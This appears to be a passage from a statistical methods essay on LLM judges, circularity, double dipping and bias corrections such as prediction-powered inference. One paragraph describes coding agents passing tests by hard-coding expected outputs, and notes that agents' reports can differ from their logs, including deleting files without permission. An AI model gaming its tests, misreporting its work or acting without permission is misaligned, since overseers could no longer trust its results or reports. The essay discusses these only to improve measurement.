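The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The .60s are correlations between two judges' scores for the same construct. When one judge scores both warmth and agreement, the scores correlate at 0.6 × .30 + 0.2, or .38. When a different judge scores each, the 0.2 due to the judge's habit is gone, and the correlation is 0.6 × .30, or .18.

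Campbell and Fiske wanted correlations for the same construct to exceed those for different constructs. They do here (.60 versus .38), but the same-judge correlation is still more than twice the cross-judge one. Judges' habits can therefore still affect the correlation even when this test is passed.

If the judges' habits correlate at .5, the cross-judge correlation between the constructs becomes 0.18 + 0.2 × .5, or .28. This is close to the true .30 only by coincidence, because the same two judges would produce a correlation of .10 between unrelated constructs. Their agreement about each construct would also rise from .60 to .70, so higher agreement between judges can result from shared habits.

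The gap between the same-judge and cross-judge cells is .20 when the judges' habits are unrelated and .10 when they correlate at .5. It would be zero if the judges shared their habits completely. A clear gap is therefore evidence of circularity, though it usually underestimates the amount. Finding no gap is reassuring only if there is some other reason to think the judges differ.

Noise can also produce a gap between same-judge and cross-judge correlations. Suppose the true correlation is still .30 and neither judge has any habits, but the construct accounts for 80% of the variance in judge 1's scores and only 40% in judge 2's. The correlation would be .24 using only judge 1's scores, .12 using only judge 2's, and .17 in both cross-judge cases. A researcher who compared only .24 with .17 might wrongly suspect that judge 1 has a habit.

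Comparing the products of the correlations avoids this mistake. If the judges differ only in random error, the product of the two same-judge correlations equals the product of the two cross-judge ones, here about .029. In the matrix above, the products are .144 and .032, so random error alone can't explain the gap. This check requires both judges to score both sides, which is a good reason to collect all four sets of scores instead of two.

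Forty prompts are too few for a firm answer, though. A gap of .20 between one same-judge cell and one cross-judge cell would have a 95% interval of roughly −.06 to .46. With 275 prompts, the interval would be about .10 to .30.

### People as the second scorer

Human raters are the obvious choice when LLM judges share errors, but they are expensive. Yang and colleagues estimate that having three people rate 2,000 replies would cost $5,000 to $7,500, at two to three minutes per reply and $25 an hour. Their two LLM judges scored that many replies for $77.81. The warmth study also has 2,000 replies, so the same estimate applies.

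People also disagree about individual replies. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study, the three trained annotators reached an alpha of only .47 on helpfulness, which was among their best results. Across all the qualities they rated, they gave identical scores 81% of the time. Both figures can be true because most replies scored near the top of the scale, so raters would often match by chance.

Low agreement on single replies matters less when the unit of analysis is the prompt. Even if only 10% of the variance in single human ratings lay between prompts, and the rest came from differences among replies and raters, the average of 50 ratings per prompt would have a reliability of .85. The researcher could therefore buy one rating per reply instead of three, for about $1,700 to $2,500, as long as she assigns replies to raters at random. If one generous person rated all 50 replies to a prompt,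 the researcher could mistake that person's generosity for an effect of the prompt.

Human errors are not independent of one another either. Kohli estimated that ten human labels in his datasets were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for labels from the nine LLMs. This comparison is biased in favor of people, because their majority vote defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct. That bias does not explain the LLMs' shared errors, which correlated at .44 on RewardBench, where the right answers did not come from that vote. In the warmth study, human scorers might well mistake friendly phrasing for agreement just as an LLM does, in which case using them would not remove the error.

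### What high agreement showed in *PERSONA*

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of model personality, checked its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, against both people and other companies' models. The researchers changed a model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal activations as it generated replies. For each of ten traits, such as outgoing or careless, they set the vector's strength at −1, 0, 1 or 2, and GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly the replies expressed the trait.

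Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then repeated the scoring. On a scale from 0 to 100, the three judges' averages never differed by more than 3.4 points for any combination of trait and strength. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges from different companies share errors and averages hide disagreement about individual replies.

The comparison with people is more convincing. Three experts with relevant doctorates rated 200 replies, 20 for each trait, without seeing the vector's strength or anyone else's scores. Scores from GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each correlated with the experts' average at .91 across traits, and at .87 or higher for every trait. If we take the experts' average as correct, no more than about 17% of the variance in the judges' scores is error. If a judge that accurate scored both variables in a correlation, its errors could make unrelated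 constructs correlate at .17 at most.

That limit may not hold for less extreme material, because the replies ranged from suppressing each trait to strongly exaggerating it. If 91% of the variance in each rater's scores came from differences between the four strengths, and the raters' scores were unrelated within each strength, their correlation would still be .91. If the configurations differed only a third as much, as ordinary system prompts might, the same raters would correlate at about .53. Range probably doesn't fully explain the agreement, because the vector for self-interest barely changed the model's behaviour, yet the judges still matched the experts at about .90 on that trait. Correlations within each strength would settle the question, but Feng and colleagues do not report them.

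They also don't report whether the two LLM judges made the same errors on the same replies. The judges' trait averages differed from the experts' by at most .08 on a five-point scale. For nine of the ten traits, one judge averaged higher than the experts and the other lower, so there is no sign of shared leniency. But an average over 20 replies could hide shared errors on individual replies.

The experts used the same rubric as the LLMs, so their ratings could not reveal a fault in it. If the rubric for "outgoing" gave credit for exclamation marks, people and models who followed it would agree and would all be wrong about the trait. The researchers present the human ratings as an answer to concerns about circularity, but their design had already ruled out the most direct kind, because they set the strength of each vector themselves instead of having a judge score it. In the warmth study,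 an LLM scores the prompts as well as the replies. A similar human check of the replies alone would leave the LLM's warmth ratings of the prompts untested.

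## Held-out metrics and held-out data

If every available judge might share the first judge's errors, the researcher can sometimes measure behaviour without a judge, for instance by marking answers against a key. Such a score is a held-out metric if it played no part in scoring, choosing or tuning the configuration features. She can also test the claim on held-out data, which are configurations, tasks or models that she sets aside until she has fixed the features and the analysis.

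Held-out metrics and held-out data can't replace each other. If an LLM rates lively prose higher on both warmth and agreement, its ratings of the two can correlate even when the traits are unrelated. If this bias produces a correlation of .20, the researcher will still get about .20 on 1,000 new prompts rated by the same LLM.

Suppose she replaces the judge with a program that marks the answers right or wrong. She measures 50 properties of her 40 prompts, none of them related to accuracy, and reports the one that correlates most strongly with it. Even if the program makes no mistakes, that correlation will average about .39 in absolute value, while the same property's expected correlation on new prompts is zero.

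### Scoring behaviour without a judge

Accuracy against known answers works well when each question has one answer and the researcher wants to measure correctness. Agreement with the user is harder to measure this way. In the warmth study, a program could check whether each reply claims that antibiotics cure colds, but a model might make that error whatever the user believes. The researcher could ask each question with and without the user's mistake, and count only the questions that the model answers correctly without it and incorrectly with it.

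The conditions of a test can also determine its result. In *Diverse Prompts*, Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025) tested four small models on thousands of prompts, some of which asked for up to ten steps of reasoning. They limited every answer to three tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the models had no room to write any steps. The number of steps requested had almost no correlation with accuracy. This mainly shows that asking for written reasoning doesn't help a model that can't write any, though the researchers take it to suggest that reasoning depth has minimal impact.

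Known answers are less useful if the model saw them in training. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (Motger, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by giving each model the first half of a test item and comparing its continuation with the real second half. The overlap averaged .105 to .165 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models probably hadn't memorised the text. Even if they had, memorised answers would tend to raise accuracy under every prompt, which is more likely to hide a correlation with prompt features than to create one.

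For code, the equivalent of an answer key is a set of tests that run the program and compare its output with the expected output. Passing them is good evidence that the code works on the inputs they cover. But an agent can pass by writing the expected outputs into the program. A test that requires one exact error message will also fail a correct solution that words the message differently. If the agent can see the tests and its AGENTS.md file contains an instruction to keep working until they pass, the pass rate partly measures whether the agent followed that instruction. The researcher should therefore score the code with tests that the agent never saw.

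Logs record what an agent did, which may differ from what it reports having done. They are well suited to measuring specific acts, such as deleting a file without permission, but less suited to measuring broad traits such as caution. An agent that often asks for permission may be cautious, but it may also have misunderstood the task or have more files to delete. Dividing the number of requests by the number of risky actions adjusts only for the number of files. Logs can also undercount actions, because a script that deletes 100 files may appear as a single command.

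Text counts measure length almost perfectly but are much less reliable for other constructs. In Contreras's study, for example, counts of phrases from a refusal list correlated negatively with human ratings of guardedness.

### Checking a count against human ratings

Before trusting a count, the researcher should compare it with human ratings of the construct, using replies from the full range of configurations. The raters should see neither the count nor the prompt. High overall agreement is not enough, because the errors may be concentrated in one kind of configuration.

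Suppose a program counts a reply as agreeing with the user whenever it contains "you're right". People read a sample of 100 replies to warm prompts and 100 to cold ones, and find that the model accepted the user's mistake in 20 of each. The program flags all 40, plus 20 warm replies that say things like "you're right to ask". It matches the human verdict on 180 of the 200 replies, or 90%, but it puts the rate of agreement at 40% for warm prompts and 20% for cold ones, when the true rates are equal.

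To detect this, the researcher has to compare the program's errors at high and low values of the feature. Here the program wrongly flags 20 warm replies and no cold ones.

### Double dipping in brain research

In 2009, neuroscientists argued fiercely about choosing variables and testing them on the same data. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels, and researchers often select some of them to analyze more closely. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, argues that using the same data for selection and analysis, known as double dipping, distorts the results unless they would be statistically independent of the selection rule if there were no real effect.

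They demonstrated the problem with scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to select voxels that responded differently in any two conditions. They then divided the data, training a classifier on the odd-numbered scanner runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified which judgment people were making with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and it did about as well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

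Selecting the voxels without using the test runs reduced accuracy for the judgment to chance, so the faulty selection had created that finding. Accuracy for the category of object fell to about 75%, which was still significant, so the faulty selection had only exaggerated that finding.

The researchers found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They didn't conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because the distortion may have been small or limited to a side result.

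A study of prompts can easily repeat this mistake. Cross-validation divides the data into parts, called folds. For each fold, it fits a model to the other folds and tests the model on the one left out. If the researcher picks the best features using all 40 prompts before cross-validating, the test folds have already influenced the choice. She has to repeat the selection for each fold, using only the other folds. Selecting features without using the behaviour scores, such as by dropping those that hardly vary, does not cause this problem.

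*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) examined studies that correlated brain activity with people's traits. Researchers explained their methods for 53 of these studies. In 28 of the 53, they had selected voxels for their correlation with the trait and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues parody this method by searching through 3,315 stocks for ones that correlated with the temperature on an Alaskan island over ten trading days, then offering to sell the resulting list, which had a correlation of −.87.

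### Fifty features and 40 configurations

The same arithmetic applies to the 50 properties of prompts. Across 40 configurations, chance correlations between unrelated variables have a standard deviation of 1/√39, or .16, and any one of them has a 5% chance of exceeding .31 in absolute size. With 50 independent features, the probability that at least one exceeds .31 is

1 − .95⁵⁰ = .92

and the largest averages about .39. If some features overlap, as word count and sentence count do, they amount to fewer than 50 separate tries and the largest correlation will be somewhat smaller. When the researcher tests the winning feature on 40 new configurations, its correlation will fall between −.31 and .31 in 95% of cases.

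Combining features makes the problem worse. On average, a linear regression on 20 features unrelated to the score will explain 51% (20/39) of the variance among the 40 configurations it was fitted to, but none of the variance among new ones.

### The replies and what they settled

In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) defended the practice that Vul and colleagues had criticized, arguing that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid single-step test of where correlations exist. In *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, Nichols and Poline (2009) said that the criticism was overstated and that its main points were already familiar to the field.

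In their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues pointed out that none of these critics denied that the correlations were inflated. They knew of only one reanalysis that used separate data for selection and measurement. In it, a correlation fell from about .81 to about .56, which reduced the variance explained from 66% to 31%.

Much of the dispute is about two different claims, that some feature is related to accuracy and that the relation has a particular strength. As the critics said, a properly corrected search can show the first. It cannot give an unbiased estimate of the strength, though readers naturally take a reported correlation as one.

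Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. Suppose the true correlation is .40 and a study of 20 people requires p < .005. Only observed correlations of about .60 or more would be significant. About 13% of such studies would find one, and those correlations would average .69. This inflation occurs even if the researcher chose the brain region in advance, provided she reports only significant results.

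### Correction for many tests and pre-registration

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 features, the threshold falls from .05 to .001, and a correlation across 40 configurations has to reach about .50 to pass. The warmth study's correlation of .50 would be only borderline if warmth was the most strongly correlated of 50 properties the researcher had tried.

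The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. For 50 tests, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with .001, the second with .002, and so on up to .05. The researcher then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and accepts that result and all those before it. If the tests are independent, the expected proportion of false findings among the accepted results is at most 5%.

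Both corrections work only if the researcher counts every test she tried, and she may not remember them all. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between preliminary plots and tests until they lose track of which came first. Pre-registration addresses the problem of untracked tests. Before collecting the data, the researcher publishes a dated plan that lists the features, the scorer, the unit of analysis, the rules for excluding data and the main test. She can still try other features later, but readers will know they were not in the plan.

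If the researcher pre-registers a plan to have one LLM rate both prompts and replies, that LLM's scoring habits will still affect both sets of ratings and produce the spurious correlation of .20. Pre-registration is also less convincing for public data, which she may already have explored. Fresh data are better, and they are usually much cheaper to collect for a study of prompts than for a study of brains.

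Data stop being held out once someone uses them to make a choice. If the researcher tests a feature on the 40 reserved configurations, dislikes the result and tries nine unrelated alternatives, the strongest of the ten correlations will average about .30 by chance.

### Why variants of one prompt belong together

Motger and colleagues ran an unusually large study of prompt wording, in which the task was to classify 625 software requirements as functional (what the software should do) or non-functional (how well it should do it, such as how fast). They started with 100 prompts that differed only in how they defined the two classes. For each of 30 linguistic measures, such as sentence length, they asked an LLM to rewrite each prompt's definitions three times, once to lower the measure, once to keep it the same and once to raise it. This gave 9,000 variants (100 × 30 × 3).

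Five open-weight models classified all the requirements under every variant, and the researchers scored the results against known labels. They then predicted each variant's average score from 124 linguistic features, including the 30 they had set out to vary. Their best method, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, explained 38 to 42% of the variance (R²), depending on which of four performance measures it predicted.

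Since the outcome is performance against known labels, a judge's bias can't explain the result. The data split is more of a concern. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation and balanced the folds so that each had the same mix of linguistic measures and rewriting targets, but they describe no step that kept the 90 variants of each original prompt in the same fold. Without such a step, for each variant in the test fold, about 80 of the other 89 variants of the same prompt would be in the training data.

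Suppose that 40% of the variance in accuracy lies between families of variants, because some originals define the classes more clearly than others. Suppose also that linguistic features have no general relation to accuracy. Each family may still have a recognisable style, since a paraphrase keeps much of the original's vocabulary and structure. A flexible model can learn to recognise a variant's family and predict the average score of the family's other 80 members. Its R² would be about .39, close to the published figures. For a new family, the model would have no such average to use, and its R² would be about zero.

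Some of the study's details are compatible with this explanation. Only 30.8% of the linguistic measures moved as intended both when the LLM tried to lower them and when it tried to raise them, so many variants may have stayed close to their originals. For F1, one of the performance measures, the random forest reached an R² of .418 and a linear model only .164. A random forest can distinguish 100 families much more easily than a linear model can. Motger and colleagues attribute the gap to non-linear relations and interactions between features, which is also plausible.

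The most important feature was the share of noun compounds, such as "quality requirements". The researchers traced it and other leading features to technical definitions, some of which listed qualities such as maintainability and portability. If those terms came from the originals, paraphrases would tend to keep them. The feature might then reflect a definition's content as well as its style.

The permutation test compares the model's R² with the values obtained after shuffling the scores. Shuffling also breaks the link between families and scores, so the result shows that the features carry information about the scores but doesn't rule out that the model is only recognising families.

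None of this shows that the published R² is wrong. If most of the variance lies within families, a grouped split might lower R² only slightly. This is simple to test by putting ten originals and all their variants in each fold. The folds would be exactly as balanced as before, because every original has one variant for each combination of measure and target. Motger and colleagues have released their data, so others can run the test.

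The split they describe suits predicting how another rewording of one of the same 100 prompts will perform, which could help someone who has already tested dozens of rewordings. But the researchers also propose scoring candidate prompts before running any LLM. If those prompts come from outside these families, the grouped test is the relevant one. Even that test would be limited, because all 100 original prompts define the same two classes.

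Treating related observations as independent is a common error in other fields. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. In studies of configuration, the related observations might be translations of one prompt, successive versions of one AGENTS.md file, or prompts that one company built from a template.

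### When the correlation changes between tasks

The prompts in Santos and colleagues' study also come in families, because their algorithm, MAP-Elites, makes new prompts by altering some of those it has kept. It sorts prompts into bins by length, number of worked examples and number of reasoning steps requested, and keeps the most accurate prompt in each bin. Accuracy is not a held-out metric for these prompts, even though a program computed it, because the algorithm used it to decide which ones to keep. The researchers also included randomly generated prompts in their correlations, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

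Santos and colleagues tested seven tasks. On logical deduction and on telling verifiable claims from unverifiable ones, accuracy was slightly lower for longer prompts and for prompts with more examples, with rank correlations of −.21 to −.24. On two other tasks, one about short stories and one that required several steps of reasoning, accuracy correlated weakly and positively, just above .1, with prompt length and lexical diversity. They call the correlations generally weak and of limited practical significance.

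Each prompt's accuracy came from only 50 questions, so the measured accuracy of a prompt with a true accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This noise would weaken the correlations, but it would not systematically reverse their sign. It also affects which prompts exceed 55%, the researchers' threshold for high performers. On a yes-or-no task, a model that guessed every answer would exceed that threshold 24% of the time.

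The positive correlation between prompt length and accuracy on the multi-step reasoning task is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Prompts without examples made up 44 to 56% of the high performers on that task, depending on the model, but only 24 to 28% of all prompts. Leaving out examples shortens a prompt, so one would expect length to correlate negatively with accuracy.

The correlations also understate the association between examples and performance on logical deduction. For every model, at least 98.8% of the high performers contained no examples. The main difference was apparently between having no examples and having any, which a correlation with the number of examples captures poorly.

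These weak correlations don't contradict Motger and colleagues' R² of about .4, because each involves one feature, whereas their random forest combined 124 features and predicted a score averaged over 625 requirements and five models. But they used only one task, so they could not have seen a relation change direction between tasks. They advise against optimising prompts for lexical variety because it did not predict performance. That may well be right for requirements, although they measured variety over 100 or 200 tokens and the original definitions had one sentence per class, so many texts may have been too short for the measure to work. The advice needs testing on other tasks before anyone applies it to them.

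### What to hold out for each claim

| Claim | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| The tested configurations differ in behaviour | New replies from the same configurations |
| The feature predicts behaviour under other configurations | Whole configurations, with all their variants |
| The relation extends to other tasks | Whole tasks, not just new questions from the same task |
| The relation extends to other models | Whole models, with their close relatives |

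New replies are the easiest to collect, but they can be falsely reassuring. Suppose the researcher picks the best of 50 unrelated features using half of the questions in the warmth study, then tests it on the other half. If the 40 prompts' average scores on the two halves correlate at .90, the chance correlation of .39 will still be about .35 on the second half. It arose from the particular prompts she had, and the new replies come from the same prompts. Vul and colleagues raise a similar concern about the reanalysis that produced .56, which divided the data by scanner run. They thought dividing it by person might be more appropriate.

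Some claims require holding out two things at once. To show that warmth predicts agreement for new prompts on new models, a researcher has to run new prompts on new models. She also has to hold out enough of each thing she wants to generalize to. If she has seven tasks and reserves one, she gets a single test of whether the relation transfers to new tasks, no matter how many questions that task contains.

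Motger and colleagues found that the linguistic features had similar importance across their five models, with rank correlations of .86 to .95. This is encouraging, but all five rankings come from the same 9,000 variants, so features that identify which original prompt a variant came from could rank highly for every model. To test transfer to a new model, they could fit the random forest to four models' scores on 90 of the original prompts and their variants, then predict the fifth model's scores on the other ten prompts and their variants. All five models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so even a good result would be weak evidence about much larger models.

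## Correcting estimates with a sample of trusted labels

Some behaviour, such as siding with a user on a matter of opinion, has no answer key, so a researcher may have to keep using an LLM judge. She can still correct for the judge's errors with trusted labels, which are careful ratings, usually by people, of a small random sample of the same texts. The correction estimates how far the errors have shifted a difference, slope or correlation and removes that shift, but it does not fix individual scores.

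### Why an accurate judge can give a wrong slope

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, work through an example in which an LLM predicts how much people would donate to a cause and a researcher compares the supporters of two parties. On average, the predictions are too high by δ/2 for one party and too low by δ/2 for the other. If the groups are the same size, the errors average zero. But the estimated difference between the parties is the true difference plus δ/2 − (−δ/2), so it is wrong by δ. Regression gives the same answer. With party Z coded as 1 or 0 and the error written as ε, the slope shifts by

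Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z) = (δ/4) / (1/4) = δ

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) gives the general rule for linear regression. When an LLM scores the outcome, the estimated slope equals the true slope plus the slope from regressing the LLM's error on the predictor. Constant leniency therefore doesn't bias the slope here either, but a judge whose scores are off by only a tenth of a point could produce a small spurious effect if they are too high under warm prompts and too low under the others.

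High accuracy limits this bias but does not remove it. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time about whether a reply agrees with the user, and half the replies come from warm prompts. If all its mistakes are false verdicts of agreement on replies to warm prompts, it misjudges 10% of those replies, and the measured difference in agreement rates is 10 percentage points too high. Many real effects are smaller than that. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, write that a 95% accurate LLM can cause "arbitrary bias", which is too strong for this case because the bias cannot exceed 10 points.

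In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records to compare accurate and inaccurate annotators. In the simulated data, a drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
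| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator's estimate was closest to the truth, but it was still too low because random mistakes in yes-or-no labels move both groups' rates towards 50%. If an annotator flips 15% of labels, a difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 7. Random error in a numerical outcome lowers the correlation but doesn't bias the slope.

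Yang and Wang also had eight LLMs re-score pupils' essays from a randomised trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 using human raters' scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 using the LLMs' scores. The largest effect from LLM scores came from a model whose scores had a correlation of .65 with the human scores, though the highest correlation among the eight was .73.

Ordinary noise might explain part of the shortfall. If these effects are in standard deviations, as effect sizes usually are, and an LLM's errors are unrelated to the programme, its estimate should be roughly 0.44 times its correlation with the human scores. That gives 0.32 for a correlation of .73 and 0.29 for .65. The second LLM's estimate was 0.35, which suggests that agreement with human scores does not reliably indicate the size of the bias.

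### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a correction that makes no assumption about how good the judge is. To estimate an average, the researcher

1. has the judge score every text;
2. draws a random sample of the texts and has people rate them;
3. averages the judge's score minus the human rating over that sample;
4. subtracts this average error from the judge's overall average.

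Angelopoulos and colleagues call the average error the rectifier. The calculation is much older than LLMs, and survey statisticians know it as the difference estimator.

Suppose 20 of the 40 prompts in the warmth study are warm, so each group has 1,000 replies. The judge rates agreement 0.60 points higher under the warm prompts, and people label 100 random replies from each group.

| | Warm prompts | Other prompts | Difference |
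|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average, all replies | 4.10 | 3.50 | 0.60 |
| Judge minus humans, labelled replies | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Corrected average | 3.60 | 3.40 | 0.20 |

Two-thirds of the apparent effect came from the judge. The uncertainty in the remaining 0.20 comes mostly from the labelled replies. If the gaps between judge and humans have a standard deviation of 1, the average gap in each group has a standard error of 1/√100, or 0.10. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.14. The corrected difference therefore has a 95% interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.48, which includes zero. The interval for the judge's bias is 0.12 to 0.68, so the researcher can be fairly sure that the judge's scores exaggerated the effect, but not that any effect remains.

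These intervals apply to new replies from the same 40 prompts. If the prompts' true averages vary within each group with a standard deviation of 0.5, using only 20 prompts per group adds a standard error of about 0.16 to any claim about new prompts, and more labels cannot reduce that error. Taking five random replies from each prompt, instead of 100 from the group as a whole, at least ensures that every prompt contributes to the correction.

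The correction improves precision only when the gaps between the judge's scores and the human ratings vary less than the human ratings do. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the 200 human labels alone would also give a standard error of 0.14, so the judge's 2,000 scores have not improved precision. *PPI++* (2023) points out that with a poor judge, the original method can give wider intervals than the labels alone.

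*PPI++* fixes this by giving the judge a weight, λ. The estimate becomes the average human rating, minus λ times the difference between the judge's average on the labelled texts and its average on the unlabelled ones. Hullman and colleagues give the best weight for an average as

λ = N/(N + n) × Cov(human, judge) / Var(judge)

where n is the number of labelled texts and N the number of unlabelled ones. With λ at 1, this is the original method, and with λ at 0 it ignores the judge.

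In the example, if the judge's scores also have a standard deviation of 1, a gap of that size implies a correlation of .50 between judge and humans. With 100 labelled and 900 unlabelled replies in each group, λ is 0.45 and the standard error falls from 0.14 to about 0.12. This is the precision that about 129 labels per group would give without the judge. At the correlation of .91 that Feng and colleagues found between their judge and experts, the equivalent would be about 390 labels.

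Published gains from LLM simulations of people have been closer to the low end. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions. In another study they describe, the gain from simulated survey answers was at most 14%. Gains may well be larger for scoring text, because a judge can read the reply it scores, whereas a simulation has to predict people's answers, which is hard.

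*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers will collect too few labels if they plan a study as if the judge's scores were true. With 1,000 perfect scores per group and a standard deviation of 1, a true difference of 0.20 would be statistically significant more than 99% of the time. With the example's 100 labels per group and no weighting, that falls to about 29%. Reaching 80% would take about 390 labels per group.

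The judge must also be independent of the labelled sample, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. Tuning the judge's instructions to match the 200 human labels would be another form of double dipping and would make the correction too small. Ludwig and colleagues sensibly suggest using labelled texts to choose the model and prompt with the least bias, but the final correction then needs a separate set of labels.

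### Design-based supervised learning

A researcher may want to label some kinds of reply more often than others, for example long replies if the judge is less accurate on them. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this, called design-based supervised learning. It requires every text to have a known, nonzero chance of receiving a human label.

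The researcher first divides the texts into several groups at random. For each group, she uses the labelled texts in the other groups to train a model that predicts the human rating from the judge's score and other known facts, such as length. Each text then gets a corrected score:

corrected score = prediction + (R / π) × (human rating − prediction)

R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the chance of receiving a label. Finally, the researcher regresses the corrected scores on warmth.

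Suppose that each reply has a 10% chance of being labelled by a human. For one labelled reply, the model predicts 5 and the human gives 4, so the corrected score is 5 + (4 − 5)/0.1, or −5. This falls outside the 1-to-7 scale because the error is multiplied by 10, so that the reply represents ten like it, nine of which have no label. The corrected scores are suitable only for averages and regressions, where the errors balance out. If long replies had a 20% chance of being labelled and short ones 5%, the researcher would multiply their errors by 5 and 20 respectively.

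If the target is a simple average and every item has an equal chance of being selected for a trusted label, using the judge's raw score as the prediction gives the same correction as prediction-powered inference with λ = 1. The extra model helps when the judge's errors follow a pattern the model can learn, such as overrating long replies.

### When the correction beats the labels alone

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 17 collections of texts by estimating how common each category was, with 100 human labels per collection. On misinformation, the LLM was 77.6% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals based on its labels alone contained the true rate only 0.6% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the corrected intervals. The typical error of the corrected estimates was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone, an improvement equivalent to adding 35% more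 human labels. On toxicity, where the LLM was only 56.6% accurate, the error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9 points, hardly enough to justify running the LLM.

Ludwig and colleagues found similar results for regressions. They repeatedly drew 5,000 descriptions of bills from the US Congress and used the human topic labels for only 250 of them. Four LLMs, with several prompts, labeled the topics, and the researchers then related each topic to facts such as the sponsor's party. The uncorrected slopes were often badly biased. The corrected ones were close to unbiased and, on average, more precise than those from the 250 human labels alone. The printed formula for the correction adds the estimated bias, but it has to be subtracted, as they write in the text, because they define the error as the LLM's label minus the human one.

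Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two methods. They used product reviews, newspaper articles, short biographies and German tweets, each labelled by three LLMs and a smaller trained classifier. For every dataset, they fitted a logistic regression with four predictors, such as the number of words, and measured how close each method's estimates were to those obtained with trusted labels for every text. They used at least 200 trusted labels because the corrections became unstable below that.

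On average, both methods gave closer estimates than the trusted labels alone at all three sample sizes (200, 1,000 and 5,000 trusted labels), and adding more machine-labelled texts tended to help. Design-based supervised learning did best overall, but its advantage disappeared when nearly every text had a trusted label. On the newspaper articles, it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and the trusted labels alone at every sample size.

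The researchers could not explain this failure, but they suggest that dividing by the labelling probability may make the estimates unstable. Their error measure could also matter. It divides each coefficient's error by its reference value, so a single coefficient near zero could dominate a dataset's result. For the warmth study, it is probably safest to compute three estimates, one with each correction and one from human labels alone. If one is far from the other two, the researcher should find out why before relying on it.

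### When an LLM also scored the feature

All the tests above corrected the outcome only. Errors in the feature are harder to handle, because a slope is the covariance of feature and outcome divided by the variance of the feature, and errors in the feature change both. Ludwig and colleagues show that the estimated slope becomes

estimated slope = a × true slope + b

Here a is the slope from regressing true warmth on judged warmth. If the judge's errors make up 40% of the variance in its warmth scores and are unrelated to everything else, a is 0.6, and a true slope of 0.50 appears as 0.30. The second term, b, is the slope from regressing the outcome's residual (the part true warmth does not explain) on judged warmth. It is nonzero if, for example, the judge rates lively prompts as warmer and lively prompts also lead to more agreement.

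The result can then depend on the choice of judge. Ludwig and colleagues used five LLMs, with nine prompts each, to label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news, and related the labels to later share returns. The size and even the direction of the estimated relation varied across combinations of model and prompt.

When LLMs score both sides, the errors on one side can also be related to the errors on the other. Write a prompt's judged warmth as W = T + e and the judged agreement of its replies as A = B + d, where T and B are the true values and e and d are the errors. Then

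Cov(W, A) = Cov(T, B) + Cov(T, d) + Cov(e, B) + Cov(e, d)

The researcher wants only the first term. The last term is the shared error, also called common-method variance, and estimating it requires knowing both errors for the same prompt.

Suppose instead that people rate the warmth of one random set of prompts and the agreement in replies to a different set. The first set gives the covariance of the warmth errors with judged agreement, Cov(e, A), and the second gives the covariance of judged warmth with the agreement errors, Cov(W, d). Both terms include the shared error, Cov(e, d), so subtracting both from Cov(W, A) removes it twice and leaves Cov(T, B) − Cov(e, d). If warmth and agreement are unrelated and the judge's habit creates a covariance of .20, the corrected estimate is .20 − .20 − .20 = −.20, which is as far from the true value of zero as the uncorrected one.

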